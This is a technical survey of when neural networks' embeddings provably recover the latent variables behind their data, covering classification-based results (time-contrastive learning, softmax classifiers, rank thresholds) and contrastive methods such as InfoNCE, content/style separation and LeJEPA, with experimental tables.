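Models from the same family share a tokenizer and training data, which makes agreement easier. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* provides a harder test by comparing models from different families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. It uses 12,800 passages of ordinary text to fit linear maps between layers a little before the middle of each model. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's vectors on new passages of the same kind, but only 13% to 47% on texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

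Probes for these two concepts transferred better than expected from those figures. They kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, though this overstates the agreement somewhat because the original probes scored close to perfect. The transferred probes put the two classes 65% to 79% as far apart as the target's own probes did. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own.

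A transferred direction can also steer the target model without matching the target's own direction. Two sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma had about 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own sentiment vector, though their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02. Successful transfer is therefore weaker evidence of shared geometry than it seems.

The middle layers of these models show some linear agreement, although no theorem guarantees any. The agreement is still well below linear equivalence, under which the linear maps between the layers would explain all the variance. Part of it may come from simple information that any language model has to store, such as the identity of the latest token.

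Residual connections may tie the coordinates of a transformer's middle layers to those of its last layer, where the softmax theorems apply. Each block adds its output to a running sum, so a direction added by a middle block can reach the last layer unchanged. This would help explain how *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* transferred steering vectors for hidden layers between sizes of GPT-2, and between sizes of Llama 3, with a map fitted only to unembeddings. But residual connections do not guarantee that the coordinates agree, because a later block can cancel what an earlier one added.

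## Recovering latent variables by classification

The results so far compare two models. To show that a model's embeddings are a linear map of the latent variables behind the data, we also need an assumption about how those variables affect the labels. The softmax proof showed that an embedding is a linear recoding of the log-odds between labels. If the true log-odds are linear in the latent variables and a suitable diversity condition holds, a classifier that matches those log-odds will have embeddings that are also linear in the latent variables. The theorems below differ mainly in how they justify the assumption that the log-odds are linear.

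### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, proved an early theorem of this kind for time series such as recordings of brain activity. They assume that n independent hidden sources z₁, …, zₙ produce n observed signals through a smooth, invertible function, which may be highly nonlinear. They train a network to identify which segment of the recording each data point came from. The network can do this only if the sources behave differently in different segments.

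In the simplest version, the density of source i in segment τ is proportional to exp(λᵢ(τ) q(zᵢ)). The function q is fixed, and only the number λᵢ(τ) changes between segments. For example, if q(z) = −z²/2, each source is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λᵢ(τ), like a signal whose loudness changes over time.

The network is a softmax classifier with a bias b(τ) for each segment. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, its log-odds equal the true ones. If the segments are equally long, Bayes' rule gives

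f(x)·(g(τ) − g(1)) + b(τ) − b(1) = log p(x | τ) − log p(x | 1).

To rewrite the right-hand side in terms of the sources, we need a factor for how much the mixing function stretches space around each point. The mixing is the same in every segment, so this factor cancels. The right-hand side becomes

Σ (λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)) q(zᵢ) + c(τ),

where the sum runs over the sources and c(τ) does not depend on x. There is one such equation for each segment. Let Λ be the matrix with a row for each segment, a column for each source, and entries λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1). If Λ has rank n and the embedding has n dimensions, we can solve the equations for the sources:

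(q(z₁), …, q(zₙ)) = A f(x) + d,

where the invertible matrix A and the vector d are the same for every data point.

The condition on Λ requires at least n + 1 segments and sources that vary in sufficiently different ways across them. Suppose there are two Gaussian sources and three segments. Both variances are 1 in the first segment, only the first source's variance falls to ½ in the second, and only the second source's variance falls to ½ in the third. The log-odds of the second segment against the first are 0.35 − z₁²/2, and those of the third against the first are 0.35 − z₂²/2. A perfect classifier therefore has to compute both squares. If the two variances were equal in every segment, all the log-odds would depend only on z₁² + z₂², which a classifier could compute without separating the two sources.

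Hyvärinen and Morioka then apply linear ICA to the embeddings, which removes the matrix A because the values q(zᵢ) are independent and non-Gaussian. This still recovers only z₁², not z₁. They prove that the sign can be recovered in principle, because the mixing is invertible, but admit the method in their proof may be very hard to carry out.

In simulations with 20 sources and nonlinear mixing, their method recovered q(zᵢ) better than three alternatives. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened as the mixing network became deeper. They also trained the method on brain recordings from nine people at rest. A linear classifier using the learned features distinguished periods of sound, images, touch and rest better than one using features from the other methods. This shows that the features are useful, but not that they match the true sources of the recordings, which are unknown.

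### Other auxiliary variables

Hyvärinen and colleagues showed that the leftover matrix A comes from the model of the sources, so a better training method could not remove it. In their more general framework, an auxiliary variable u replaces the segment number, and the network's score is a sum of terms that each depend on u and one feature. If u affects the sources in complex enough ways, each feature recovers one source up to an invertible function, with no linear mixing left.

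For each value of u, the first and second derivatives of the n sources' log-densities form a vector of 2n numbers. The exact condition requires 2n + 1 values of u for which the differences between the vector at one value and the vectors at the other 2n are linearly independent. In time-contrastive learning, the two derivatives for source i are λᵢ(u) q′(zᵢ) and λᵢ(u) q″(zᵢ). Changing u multiplies both by the same factor, so the differences span at most n dimensions and the condition fails.

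A Gaussian source meets the condition if both its mean and its variance change with u. The first and second derivatives of its log-density with respect to z are (mean − z)/variance and −1/variance. Suppose three values of u give (mean, variance) pairs of (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, ½). Subtracting the first derivative vector from the other two gives (1, 0) and (−z, −1), which are linearly independent for every z. Hyvärinen and colleagues incorrectly list this family among those that are too simple.

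This stronger result doesn't apply to an ordinary softmax classifier, because its last layer is linear. For Gaussian sources of this kind, the log-odds are linear in the sources and their squares. The classifier may therefore need a 2n-dimensional embedding, which can mix all 2n quantities.

The framework requires the sources to be independent of one another given u, which is a demanding condition when u is a class label. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that independence can fail if u is a function of the observed data. For instance, suppose two latent variables are independent and the label indicates whether their sum is positive. Among the positive examples, a low value of one variable implies a high value of the other, so the variables are no longer independent given the label.

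Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, relaxed this assumption. They model the distribution of the data x given an auxiliary variable y as

p(x | y) = exp(−f(x)·g(y)) / Z(y).

Here the normaliser Z(y) makes the probabilities of all possible x add up to one, whereas a softmax classifier's normaliser sums over labels. Z(y) depends on y, so it doesn't cancel when we compare two values of y. Two such models with equal densities can therefore differ by a constant vector as well as a matrix, f′ = A f + c. This first result only compares models with each other and makes no assumptions about latent variables. It also allows f(x) to have more dimensions than x.

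To connect the model to latent variables, Khemakhem and colleagues assume that their density has the form

p(z | y) = μ(z) exp(Σ Tᵢ(zᵢ)·λᵢ(y) − Γ(y)),

where Γ(y) normalises the density. The factor μ(z) can make the latent variables depend on one another in any way, as long as it is the same for every y. It then cancels from the log-odds, just as the stretching factor did in time-contrastive learning. The log-odds are linear in the functions Tᵢ(zᵢ) whether or not the latent variables are independent. Time-contrastive learning likewise needs independence only for its final ICA step.

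Recovery up to a linear map is not enough for some uses. Khemakhem and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that infers causes and effects by testing whether the recovered latent variables are independent of the observed ones. The test works for the true latent variables but not for mixtures of them. They note that the mixing may do no harm when only a classifier will use the representation.

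### Clusters on a sphere

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, extended this approach to ordinary image classifiers. In their model of the data, all classes are equally common, and each class c has a unit vector v_c in a d-dimensional space. The latent vector z of an image is also a unit vector, and its density given the class is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a normal distribution on a sphere. κ determines how tightly the latent vectors of a class cluster around v_c. A continuous, one-to-one function maps each z to an image.

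The log-odds of class c against class k are then κ(v_c − v_k)·z, which is linear in z. A classifier that minimises cross-entropy matches these log-odds, so

f(x)·(g(c) − g(k)) = κ(v_c − v_k)·z.

Suppose that the differences between the class vectors span the space, which requires at least d + 1 classes, and that the embedding also has d dimensions. Stacking the equations for d classes with linearly independent differences from class k, as in the softmax proof, then gives

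Lᵀ f(x) = κ Vᵀ z,

where the columns of V are the differences between class vectors and those of L are the corresponding differences between unembeddings. As z varies over the sphere, the right-hand side spans all d dimensions. L must therefore be invertible, and f(x) is an invertible matrix times z. (Reizinger and colleagues use a theorem from topology at this step, but counting dimensions is enough.)

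The assumption of equally common classes is easy to relax. Unequal frequencies add a constant to each of the log-odds, and bias terms in the output layer can absorb these constants.

Reizinger and colleagues first prove their result for DIET, a method that gives every training image its own label and trains a network to recognise the image after random alterations. At the optimum, all images of the same class have the same unembedding. If the embeddings and unembeddings all have length 1, the matrix relating f(x) to z is a rotation or a reflection. The proof assumes that altered versions of a single image vary as much as different images from its class, which is unrealistic for most alterations. Reizinger and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work, and their theorem for class labels does not need it.

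To test the theorem, they generated latent vectors from the model, transformed them with an invertible network and trained classifiers on the results. They measured how much of the variance in the latent vectors a linear map from the embeddings could explain. The baseline has five latent dimensions, 100 classes and κ = 10, and each other row changes one setting.

| Setting | Variance explained, with class labels |
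|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.8% |
| 10 latent dimensions | 97.2% |
| 20 latent dimensions | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| κ = 5 | 99.7% |
| κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| Normal clusters | 99.6% |
| Laplace clusters | 85.4% |

Instance labels gave slightly lower scores in most settings, such as 99.0% in the baseline.

The low score at κ = 50 is a concern for real images, because most photographs in a typical dataset have one obvious label and so may resemble these tight clusters more than the baseline. When clusters are this tight, each latent vector almost completely determines its label, so the network can bring the loss close to its minimum with coarse features. The remaining gradient is then too weak compared with its noise to refine those features. Larger batches helped. The weak gradient is related to the problem with KL divergence in the last-layer theorems, since the log-odds between improbable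 labels barely affect the loss.

Normal and Laplace clusters both violate the stated assumptions, but only the Laplace clusters lower the score much. The form of the log-odds may explain the difference. For normal clusters with equal variance, the squared length of z cancels, leaving the log-odds linear in z. For Laplace clusters, the log-odds depend on the absolute distance between each coordinate of z and the cluster centres. Once a coordinate lies beyond all the centres, moving it further out changes all these distances equally and leaves the log-odds the same, so the classifier can predict the cluster without encoding how far out the coordinate is. Consistent with this, recovery improved in a further experiment when Reizinger and colleagues cut off the tails of the Laplace distribution.

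Replacing up to 80% of the labels with random ones hardly lowered the scores. Such noise changes the optimal logits, although Reizinger and colleagues explain the result by arguing that it shouldn't. With 100 classes and 80% noise, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 become about 0.188 and 0.008, so the odds between the two classes fall from 9,000 to about 23. The log-odds are then no longer linear in z, so the theorem does not apply. The experiment suggests that good recovery doesn't always require exactly linear log-odds.

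### Evidence from images

Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify the object in an image, using datasets with known factors such as position and size. They fitted linear maps from the 512-dimensional embeddings to these factors. The table compares some of the correlations between predicted and true values with those for linear maps fitted directly to the pixels.

| Dataset | Factor | Pixels | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
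|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Size | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| dSprites | Horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | Object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D, real images | Horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| MPI 3D, real images | Vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| smallNORB | Elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

These correlations are high, but the theorem does not explain them. The dSprites dataset has only three shapes to classify, so the shifted unembeddings span at most two of the 512 dimensions. Each shape appears at every combination of position and size, so position gives no information about shape and has no effect on the true log-odds. A perfect classifier could therefore discard position or store it nonlinearly.

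The networks may have kept this information simply because their layers did not remove it. Comparing them with untrained networks would have helped test this, but Reizinger and colleagues compare them only with raw pixels.

Reizinger and colleagues do include untrained networks in an experiment on ImageNet photographs. Human annotators had marked whether each photograph was unusual in brightness, texture, shape or other respects. Linear classifiers could predict most of these annotations better than chance from the embeddings of a trained ResNet-50 and a trained vision transformer. The classifiers could also predict some factors, including brightness, from untrained networks or raw pixels. The researchers acknowledge that the annotated factors are probably not the true latent variables. Predicting a factor better than chance is also a much weaker result than recovering it exactly with a linear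 map.

### When the embedding has too few dimensions

The theorem for spherical clusters assumes that every latent dimension helps to distinguish the classes and that the embedding has room for all of them. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, examine what happens without these assumptions. They assume directly that the true probabilities are

p(y | z) = softmax(W z),

where W has a row of weights for each label. Let r be the rank of W after we shift its rows to sum to zero. This is the number of independent combinations of latent variables that affect the labels.

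Their Theorem 4.1 covers embeddings with at least r dimensions. At the minimum of the cross-entropy,

f(x) = A z + ν(z),

where A has rank r and ν(z) has no effect on the predictions. The part of the embedding that affects the labels is therefore linear in z, while ν(z) can be any continuous function that stays in the unused directions. The proof again matches the log-odds, after noting that a linear embedding with r dimensions is enough to predict perfectly. The rank r is the effective complexity defined by Marconato and colleagues, applied to the true distribution instead of to a model.

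The threshold is the rank of the label weights, and there can be more latent variables than that. For example, suppose there are three latent variables, but the labels depend only on z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. Then r is 2, and the embedding (z₁ + z₃, z₂ + z₃) predicts perfectly. Each latent variable has its own direction in this embedding: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). However, no linear probe can recover z₁ in general, because raising z₁ and z₂ by 1 and lowering z₃ by 1 leaves the embedding unchanged. (Zhou and Klindt also give further conditions under which individual latent variables are recoverable.)

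The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the log-odds are linear in z. Any distribution whose log-odds have finite rank satisfies this assumption for some choice of z, because we can define the latent variables as a suitable list of log-odds. The theorem applies to quantities such as position or colour only if the log-odds are linear in those quantities. In the earlier example with three tokens, one of the log-odds was z₁³, so a perfect model represented z₁³ linearly but not z₁.

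Embeddings with fewer than r dimensions cannot predict perfectly in general. Theorem 4.2 states that the best encoder in this case is generically nonlinear, meaning that it can be linear only for special label weights.

The proof uses the fact that, for each input to an optimal embedding, the average of the unembeddings weighted by the model's probabilities must equal the average weighted by the true probabilities. If the two averages differed, a small change in the embedding would reduce the loss. Suppose that the optimal embedding is A z, with fewer than r dimensions. Then some direction in latent space affects the labels but not the embedding. Moving z in this direction doesn't change the model's average, so the true average must also stay the same even though the true probabilities change. Zhou and Klindt show that, for generic weights, this is possible only if all the unembeddings are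 equal. The model would then give every label the same probability for every input, and another linear embedding would have a lower loss.

Labels built from separate attributes may be an exception. Suppose four labels combine two yes-or-no attributes, where z₁ determines the odds of the first and z₂ the odds of the second. A one-dimensional embedding could track z₁ and ignore z₂, with unembeddings that depend only on the first attribute. Changing z₂ would then leave the true average unchanged, so the proof does not rule out this linear embedding. Words also differ in partly separate ways, such as capitalisation and grammatical number, so a language model's label weights may not be generic.

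To test the threshold, Zhou and Klindt generated data with eight latent variables, 64 labels and label weights of rank 8. They trained linear encoders and networks with three hidden layers to produce embeddings with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 dimensions. With fewer than eight dimensions, the nonlinear network had a lower KL divergence from the true probabilities than the linear encoder for each of three latent distributions. With eight or ten dimensions, both divergences were close to zero.

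The two theorems predict this pattern. However, the reported results include only the KL divergence, so they don't show how far the network's embeddings are from linear. The label weights also had equal strength in all eight directions, so leaving any of them out makes the fit much worse.

### Language models with more latents than dimensions

A language model probably has to track far more properties of a text than its embedding has dimensions. A linear representation could still exist, because the properties might affect the next token through a smaller number of combinations. For the smallest GPT-2, that number would have to be at most 768.

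The answer is hard to establish because most long passages occur only once and we can't observe the true probabilities of their continuations. The earlier finding that logits of rank 2,560 closely match next-token frequencies is encouraging for models of at least that width, but it may not hold for larger samples of text.

If the rank exceeds the width, we should generally expect the best embedding to be a nonlinear function of the latent variables. A linear probe might then recover a latent variable only approximately, and adding a fixed steering vector might change that variable by different amounts in different texts.

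These effects could be small. Theorem 4.2 shows the optimum is not exactly linear but puts no lower limit on the nonlinearity. If a few hundred combinations account for nearly all the variation in the log-odds, a linear encoder that tracks only those could be almost as good as the best nonlinear one. Small departures from linearity would be compatible with probes and steering vectors that work well in practice. The sweep over dimensions doesn't test this case, because its eight directions were equally strong.

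We cannot tell whether models are below the threshold by comparing them with each other. Two narrow models that make the same predictions are linearly equivalent under the diversity condition, even if both represent the latent variables nonlinearly. To detect the distortion, we would need to know the latent variables, or at least have good measurements of them.

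## Recovering latent variables by contrasting pairs

Contrastive models learn from pairs of related observations, such as two crops of the same photograph, so they need no labels. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) proves that such a model can recover the latent variables behind the data up to a rotation or reflection. This leaves less ambiguity than most of the classification theorems, which allow any invertible matrix. But the contrastive proof makes strong assumptions about how the two observations in a pair differ, and ordinary training pairs often violate them.

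### Pairs on a sphere

In the model of the data, the latent vector z of each observation is a unit vector in d dimensions, and all directions are equally likely. Given z, the partner's latent vector z⁺ has a density proportional to exp(κ z·z⁺). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution from the previous section, centred on z instead of a class vector. A one-to-one function turns latent vectors into observations, and the distractors are random draws from the whole dataset.

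A single network f embeds both members of a pair and scales the embeddings to length 1. The score of a candidate x′ is f(x)·f(x′)/τ, where the temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax separates the candidates. Let h(z) be the embedding of the observation with latent vector z.

The first step is to find the best possible scores. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate with latent vector z′ is the true partner is proportional to p(z′ | z)/p(z′), its density as a partner divided by its density as a distractor. The denominator is the same for all candidates, because the latent vectors are uniform. The contrastive loss therefore reaches its minimum when

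h(z)·h(z′)/τ = κ z·z′ + c(z),

where c(z) has no effect because it adds the same amount to every candidate's score. (Zimmermann and colleagues take the limit of infinitely many distractors, but this argument works for any number.)

Next, set z′ equal to z. Both vectors have length 1, so 1/τ = κ + c(z), and c(z) must be a constant. If the temperature is 1/κ, the constant is zero and

h(z)·h(z′) = z·z′.

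At any other temperature, no d-dimensional embedding of length 1 could satisfy the equation exactly. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the embeddings' length fits the temperature.

The last step is to show that a map h that preserves inner products is linear. Let e₁, …, e_d be the coordinate axes of the latent space, and let qᵢ = h(eᵢ). Because h preserves inner products, the vectors q₁, …, q_d have length 1 and are at right angles, so they can serve as new axes. The i-th coordinate of h(z) along these axes is h(z)·qᵢ = z·eᵢ = zᵢ. Therefore h(z) = Q z, where Q has columns q₁, …, q_d and is a rotation or reflection. The original proof instead extends the Mazur–Ulam theorem, a classical result about maps that preserve distances.

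In two dimensions, each latent vector is a point on a circle at some angle θ. An encoder that mapped every θ to θ + 0.5 sin θ would keep all the information but would not minimise the loss. The latent vectors at 0° and 180° are equally likely to be paired with the one at 90°, yet their embeddings would have inner products of −0.48 and 0.48 with its embedding.

### Why only a rotation is left

In a general softmax model, f and g are separate functions, so g can compensate for any invertible matrix applied to f. Here one network computes both, so the matrix must equal its own inverse transpose, as in the metric-learning model earlier, which makes it a rotation or reflection. Fixing the length of the embeddings at 1 would also ensure this, even with two separate networks, because only a rotation or reflection keeps every unit vector at length 1. Without fixed lengths, two networks could stretch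 a latent variable in one embedding and shrink it in the other.

This argument explains why two trained models differ only by a rotation or reflection. The theorem relates the models to the latent variables by assuming that partners follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution. If we relabelled the angles on the circle as θ + 0.5 sin θ, the pairs would no longer follow that distribution in the new coordinates. So the theorem recovers the coordinates in which they do, which may not be the ones a person would choose.

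Zimmermann and colleagues also proved versions for latent variables in a convex region such as a box, with scores based on distances instead of inner products. These recover the latent variables up to a linear map and a shift. If partners follow a Laplace distribution, their density depends on the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. A matching score then leaves only the order, signs and scale of the coordinates unknown. A 45° rotation, for instance, is ruled out because it would turn the difference (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71) and raise the sum from 1 to 1.41.

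### Simulations and rendered images

To test the theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues generated ten latent variables, transformed them with an invertible network and trained an encoder on the outputs. When its assumptions held, a linear map from the embeddings explained more than 99% of the variance in the latent variables. The map still explained about 98% or more when they drew partners from normal or Laplace distributions, made the latent variables non-uniform, or replaced the sphere with a box or an unbounded space.

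All of these violations preserved the assumption that every latent variable changes by about the same amount between the two members of a pair.

For a more realistic test, they created 3DIdent, a set of rendered images of a teapot. Ten latent variables set the teapot's position and rotation, the position of a spotlight, and the hues of the teapot, spotlight and background. When pairs were chosen by making small random changes to the latent variables, a linear map from the embeddings explained more than 95% of the latent variables' variance on new images. This fell to about two-thirds when the embeddings had to lie on a sphere, which doesn't match the box that the latent variables came from. It fell to less than half when pairs were made by standard augmentations, such as random crops and colour changes. This last result matters most in practice because most contrastive image models get their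 pairs from augmentations.

### Augmentations that leave some latents fixed

Augmentations are supposed to preserve what an image shows. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the latent variables into content, which is identical in both views, and style, which may change. It proves that training recovers the content variables as a block, up to an invertible map, and discards style. Unlike most such theorems, this one allows the latent variables to depend on one another, and content may influence style.

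In the version closest to practice, the encoder has one output between 0 and 1 for each content variable, so the number of content variables must be known. The loss is the average squared distance between the embeddings of the two views, minus the entropy of the embeddings. The entropy is highest when the embeddings fill the available cube uniformly. (The contrastive loss behaves similarly when there are many distractors.)

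A function of content alone gives both views the same embedding. Darmois's construction, which produces the false signals in nonlinear ICA, shows that some such function also distributes the embeddings uniformly over the cube. So every minimiser must have both properties. It cannot depend on style, because the two views would then sometimes get different embeddings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that it must also be an invertible function of content for the embeddings to be uniform.

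The result is much weaker than linear recovery because partners always have exactly the same content, so the pairs give no information about distances between different contents. In the spherical model, by contrast, how often two latent vectors occur as partners shows how far apart they are.

*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that recovery up to a rotation or reflection requires partners to vary enough around each latent vector. When they don't, the contrastive loss can be lower for encoders that distort distances. In an experiment with linear mixing, the share of variance that a linear map explained fell from 100% to 5% when this condition failed. A modified loss, which draws separate distractors for each data point, raised the share to 65%. The undistorted solution is one of the minimisers of this loss, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

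In von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations with five content and five style variables, the embeddings explained 98% to 100% of the variance in content. They explained 6% to 7% of the variance in style when all the latent variables were independent, 37% when variables within each group depended on one another, and 80% when content also influenced style. An encoder that discards style can therefore still produce embeddings that predict much of it.

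They also added six object classes to 3DIdent and made some latent variables depend on others. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier for the class, and the share of variance that nonlinear regression explained for three other variables. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.14.

| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
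| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Changed position variables | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

With small crops alone, the network learned the background hue and nothing else in the table. Almost any crop shows some background, so the network can easily match two crops by background colour, whereas the object may be missing from one of them. Colour distortion removes this shortcut, and the network then learns the class.

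The first row is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Distorting colours does not change which object an image shows, so the class should count as content, yet the classifier identified it only 42% of the time. The theorem assumes continuous latent variables and a perfectly minimised loss, and neither assumption holds here.

### Latents that change by different amounts

A strict division into content and style is also unrealistic, since a slight blur may change sharpness a little while a tight crop changes position a lot. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, replace it with a continuous scale. In their model, latent vectors are uniform on a sphere, and the density of a partner is proportional to

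exp(−Σ λᵢ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ)²).

A large λᵢ means that latent variable i hardly changes within a pair. If all the λᵢ are equal, this is the model of Zimmermann and colleagues.

When some latent variables change more than others between the two members of a positive pair, the ordinary contrastive loss cannot match the true density ratio, because its score treats all directions alike. In simulations with two groups of latent variables, a linear map from embeddings trained with this loss explained almost none of the variance in the more changeable group.

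Rusak and colleagues solve this with a loss called AnInfoNCE, which measures distances using a learned weight for each coordinate of the embedding. They prove that it recovers the latent vector up to a rotation or reflection within each group of latent variables that share a λ. A rotation that mixed a stable variable with a changeable one would not fit the learned weights. If every λᵢ is different, only the order and signs of the variables remain unknown. Unequal changes therefore help identify the variables under this loss, although they cause the ordinary loss to discard information.

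On images of digits generated from ten latent variables with λ between 5 and 200, a linear map from the method's embeddings explained 99.6% of the variance, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary loss.

The true latent variables of real photographs are unknown, so Rusak and colleagues tested how well linear classifiers could use the embeddings to detect augmentations, such as changes in brightness or hue. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

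| Dataset | Loss | Class accuracy | Detecting augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

AnInfoNCE kept more information about style but made the class harder to predict from the representation. These figures come from the layer practitioners normally use, before a small final network called the projection head. The theorem covers the projection head's output, where ImageNet class accuracy fell even further, from 57.7% to 26.7%.

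Rusak and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the augmentations. They used a generative model of digit images to estimate the latent vectors of augmented images, and found that partners did not follow the assumed distribution and sometimes formed two separate clusters. On the extended version of 3DIdent, the trade-off disappeared when they changed the latent variables directly. Nonlinear regression on the AnInfoNCE embeddings then explained 94% of the variance, but a linear map explained only 38%. The embeddings therefore contained most of the information, but not in the linear form that the theorem guarantees when all its assumptions hold.

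### Images and captions

Some contrastive models learn from pairs of different kinds of data, such as images and captions. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer et al., 2023) extends the theorem about content and style to such pairs. Each kind of data has its own function from latent variables to observations, and may have latent variables that the other lacks. Contrastive training recovers the shared variables as a block, again up to an invertible map. Simulations and an experiment on image-text pairs support the result.

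Suppose a photograph's caption is "a red car on a bridge". The photograph and caption share the car, its colour and the bridge, but not the camera angle or the weather, so the photograph's embedding is not guaranteed to keep those last two. As with style, some of this private information may still be predictable from what is shared.

Rusak and colleagues connect this loss of information to known weaknesses of CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and captions. Systems built on CLIP have trouble with fine visual detail and with matching attributes to the right objects. The theorem is consistent with these failures but may not explain them, since captions often mention attributes.

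### Replacing distractors with a Gaussian regulariser

Distractors prevent a network from giving every input the same embedding. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) prevents this without distractors. It pulls the embeddings of the two views together and adds a regulariser that pushes the distribution of all embeddings towards a standard normal, in which the coordinates are independent and have variance 1.

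Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that this also recovers latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. They assume that the d latent variables are independent and standard normal, and that the embedding has d dimensions. The latent vector of the second view is

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard normal noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the same for every latent variable. As before, an invertible function turns latent vectors into observations.

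Since the regulariser fixes the variance of each coordinate, bringing the two views closer means raising their correlation. Any function of normal variables splits into uncorrelated parts of degree one, two, three and so on. The part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ between the views. If ρ = 0.9, for example, the correlation is 0.9 for z₁ and 0.81 for (z₁² − 1)/√2. Any nonlinear part of a coordinate therefore lowers its correlation, so the best embedding is linear. Its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so its matrix must be a rotation or reflection.

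The proof uses only the variances and covariances of the embeddings, so it also applies to VICReg, an older method that controls these quantities without requiring a normal distribution.

Further analysis of the embeddings' distribution cannot remove the rotation, because a standard normal distribution is unchanged by any rotation. Linear ICA fails for the same reason. *DSReg* (2026) gives the example of a controller that can change only one coordinate at a time. If the coordinates mix an object's position with the lighting, the controller cannot move the object without also changing the light. Klindt and colleagues prove that the rotation does no harm in planning problems whose objective depends only on quantities that rotations preserve, such as the distance to a goal.

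### Why the latent variables have to be normal

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for independent latent variables that have the same distribution in both views and change by additive noise. Exact linear recovery of these variables is possible only if they are normally distributed.

We can see why from a latent variable that drifts continuously under constant noise. Its average drift is proportional to the slope of log p, where p is the variable's long-run density. A linear function can be the most predictable only if the drift is proportional to the distance from the mean. The slope of log p is then linear, so log p is a downward parabola and p is a normal density.

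For other distributions, the most predictable function is monotonic but curved. The curve may be slight. A variable that wanders between walls at 0 and 1 ends up uniformly distributed, and its most predictable function is cos(πz), but a straight line explains 98.6% of the variance of this function. (The spherical theorem, which also recovers non-normal latent variables linearly, doesn't contradict the converse, because the coordinates of a point on a sphere are not independent.)

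Yang, in *Close Read*, considers the first theorem correct and illuminating but thinks the converse is weaker than it sounds, because its proof assumes the main analytical facts it relies on. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean but entered standard lemmas from the literature as axioms. The proof of the converse also treats the latent variables as continuous processes, although the stated assumptions allow sudden jumps.

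### How the theorem holds up in practice

Another result covers imperfect training. If the loss between the views is 5% above the minimum for embeddings with the same total variance, at most about 5%/ρ of that variance can be nonlinear. This is far more useful than the bounds on KL divergence for softmax models, though it relies on knowing how the latent variables are distributed. The guarantee that the linear part is close to a rotation is weaker, because its error bound grows with the square of the dimension. With 1,000 latent variables and a loss 5% above the minimum, the bound exceeds the total variance.

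In simulations, Klindt and colleagues transformed between 2 and 4,096 normally distributed latent variables with an invertible network. With LeJEPA's regulariser, a linear map from the embeddings explained more than 99.9% of the variance throughout, although 4,096 variables required batches of 1,024 examples instead of 256. With the contrastive loss, it explained only 65% for 64 latent variables and 73% for 2,048. A linear map fitted directly to the transformed data explained 74% and 77%, so in these cases contrastive training made the latent variables harder to recover linearly. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to a fixed setting in the loss that determines how quickly similarity falls with distance.

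On the annotated ImageNet photographs from the previous section, linear classifiers using LeJEPA embeddings predicted the factors with an average balanced accuracy of 0.677, compared with 0.555 for raw pixels. LeJEPA also scored higher than the other methods in the comparison.

The most informative failure came from Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints. When Klindt and colleagues sampled the joint angles from a normal distribution and used closely related pairs, a linear map between the angles and the embeddings explained 95% of the variance. They then took pairs of frames from recordings of the arm reaching for targets. For each joint, the table gives the correlation between its angles in the two frames and the share of the angle's variance that a linear map from the embeddings explained.

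| Frames apart | Correlation, joint 1 | Correlation, joint 2 | Explained, joint 1 | Explained, joint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

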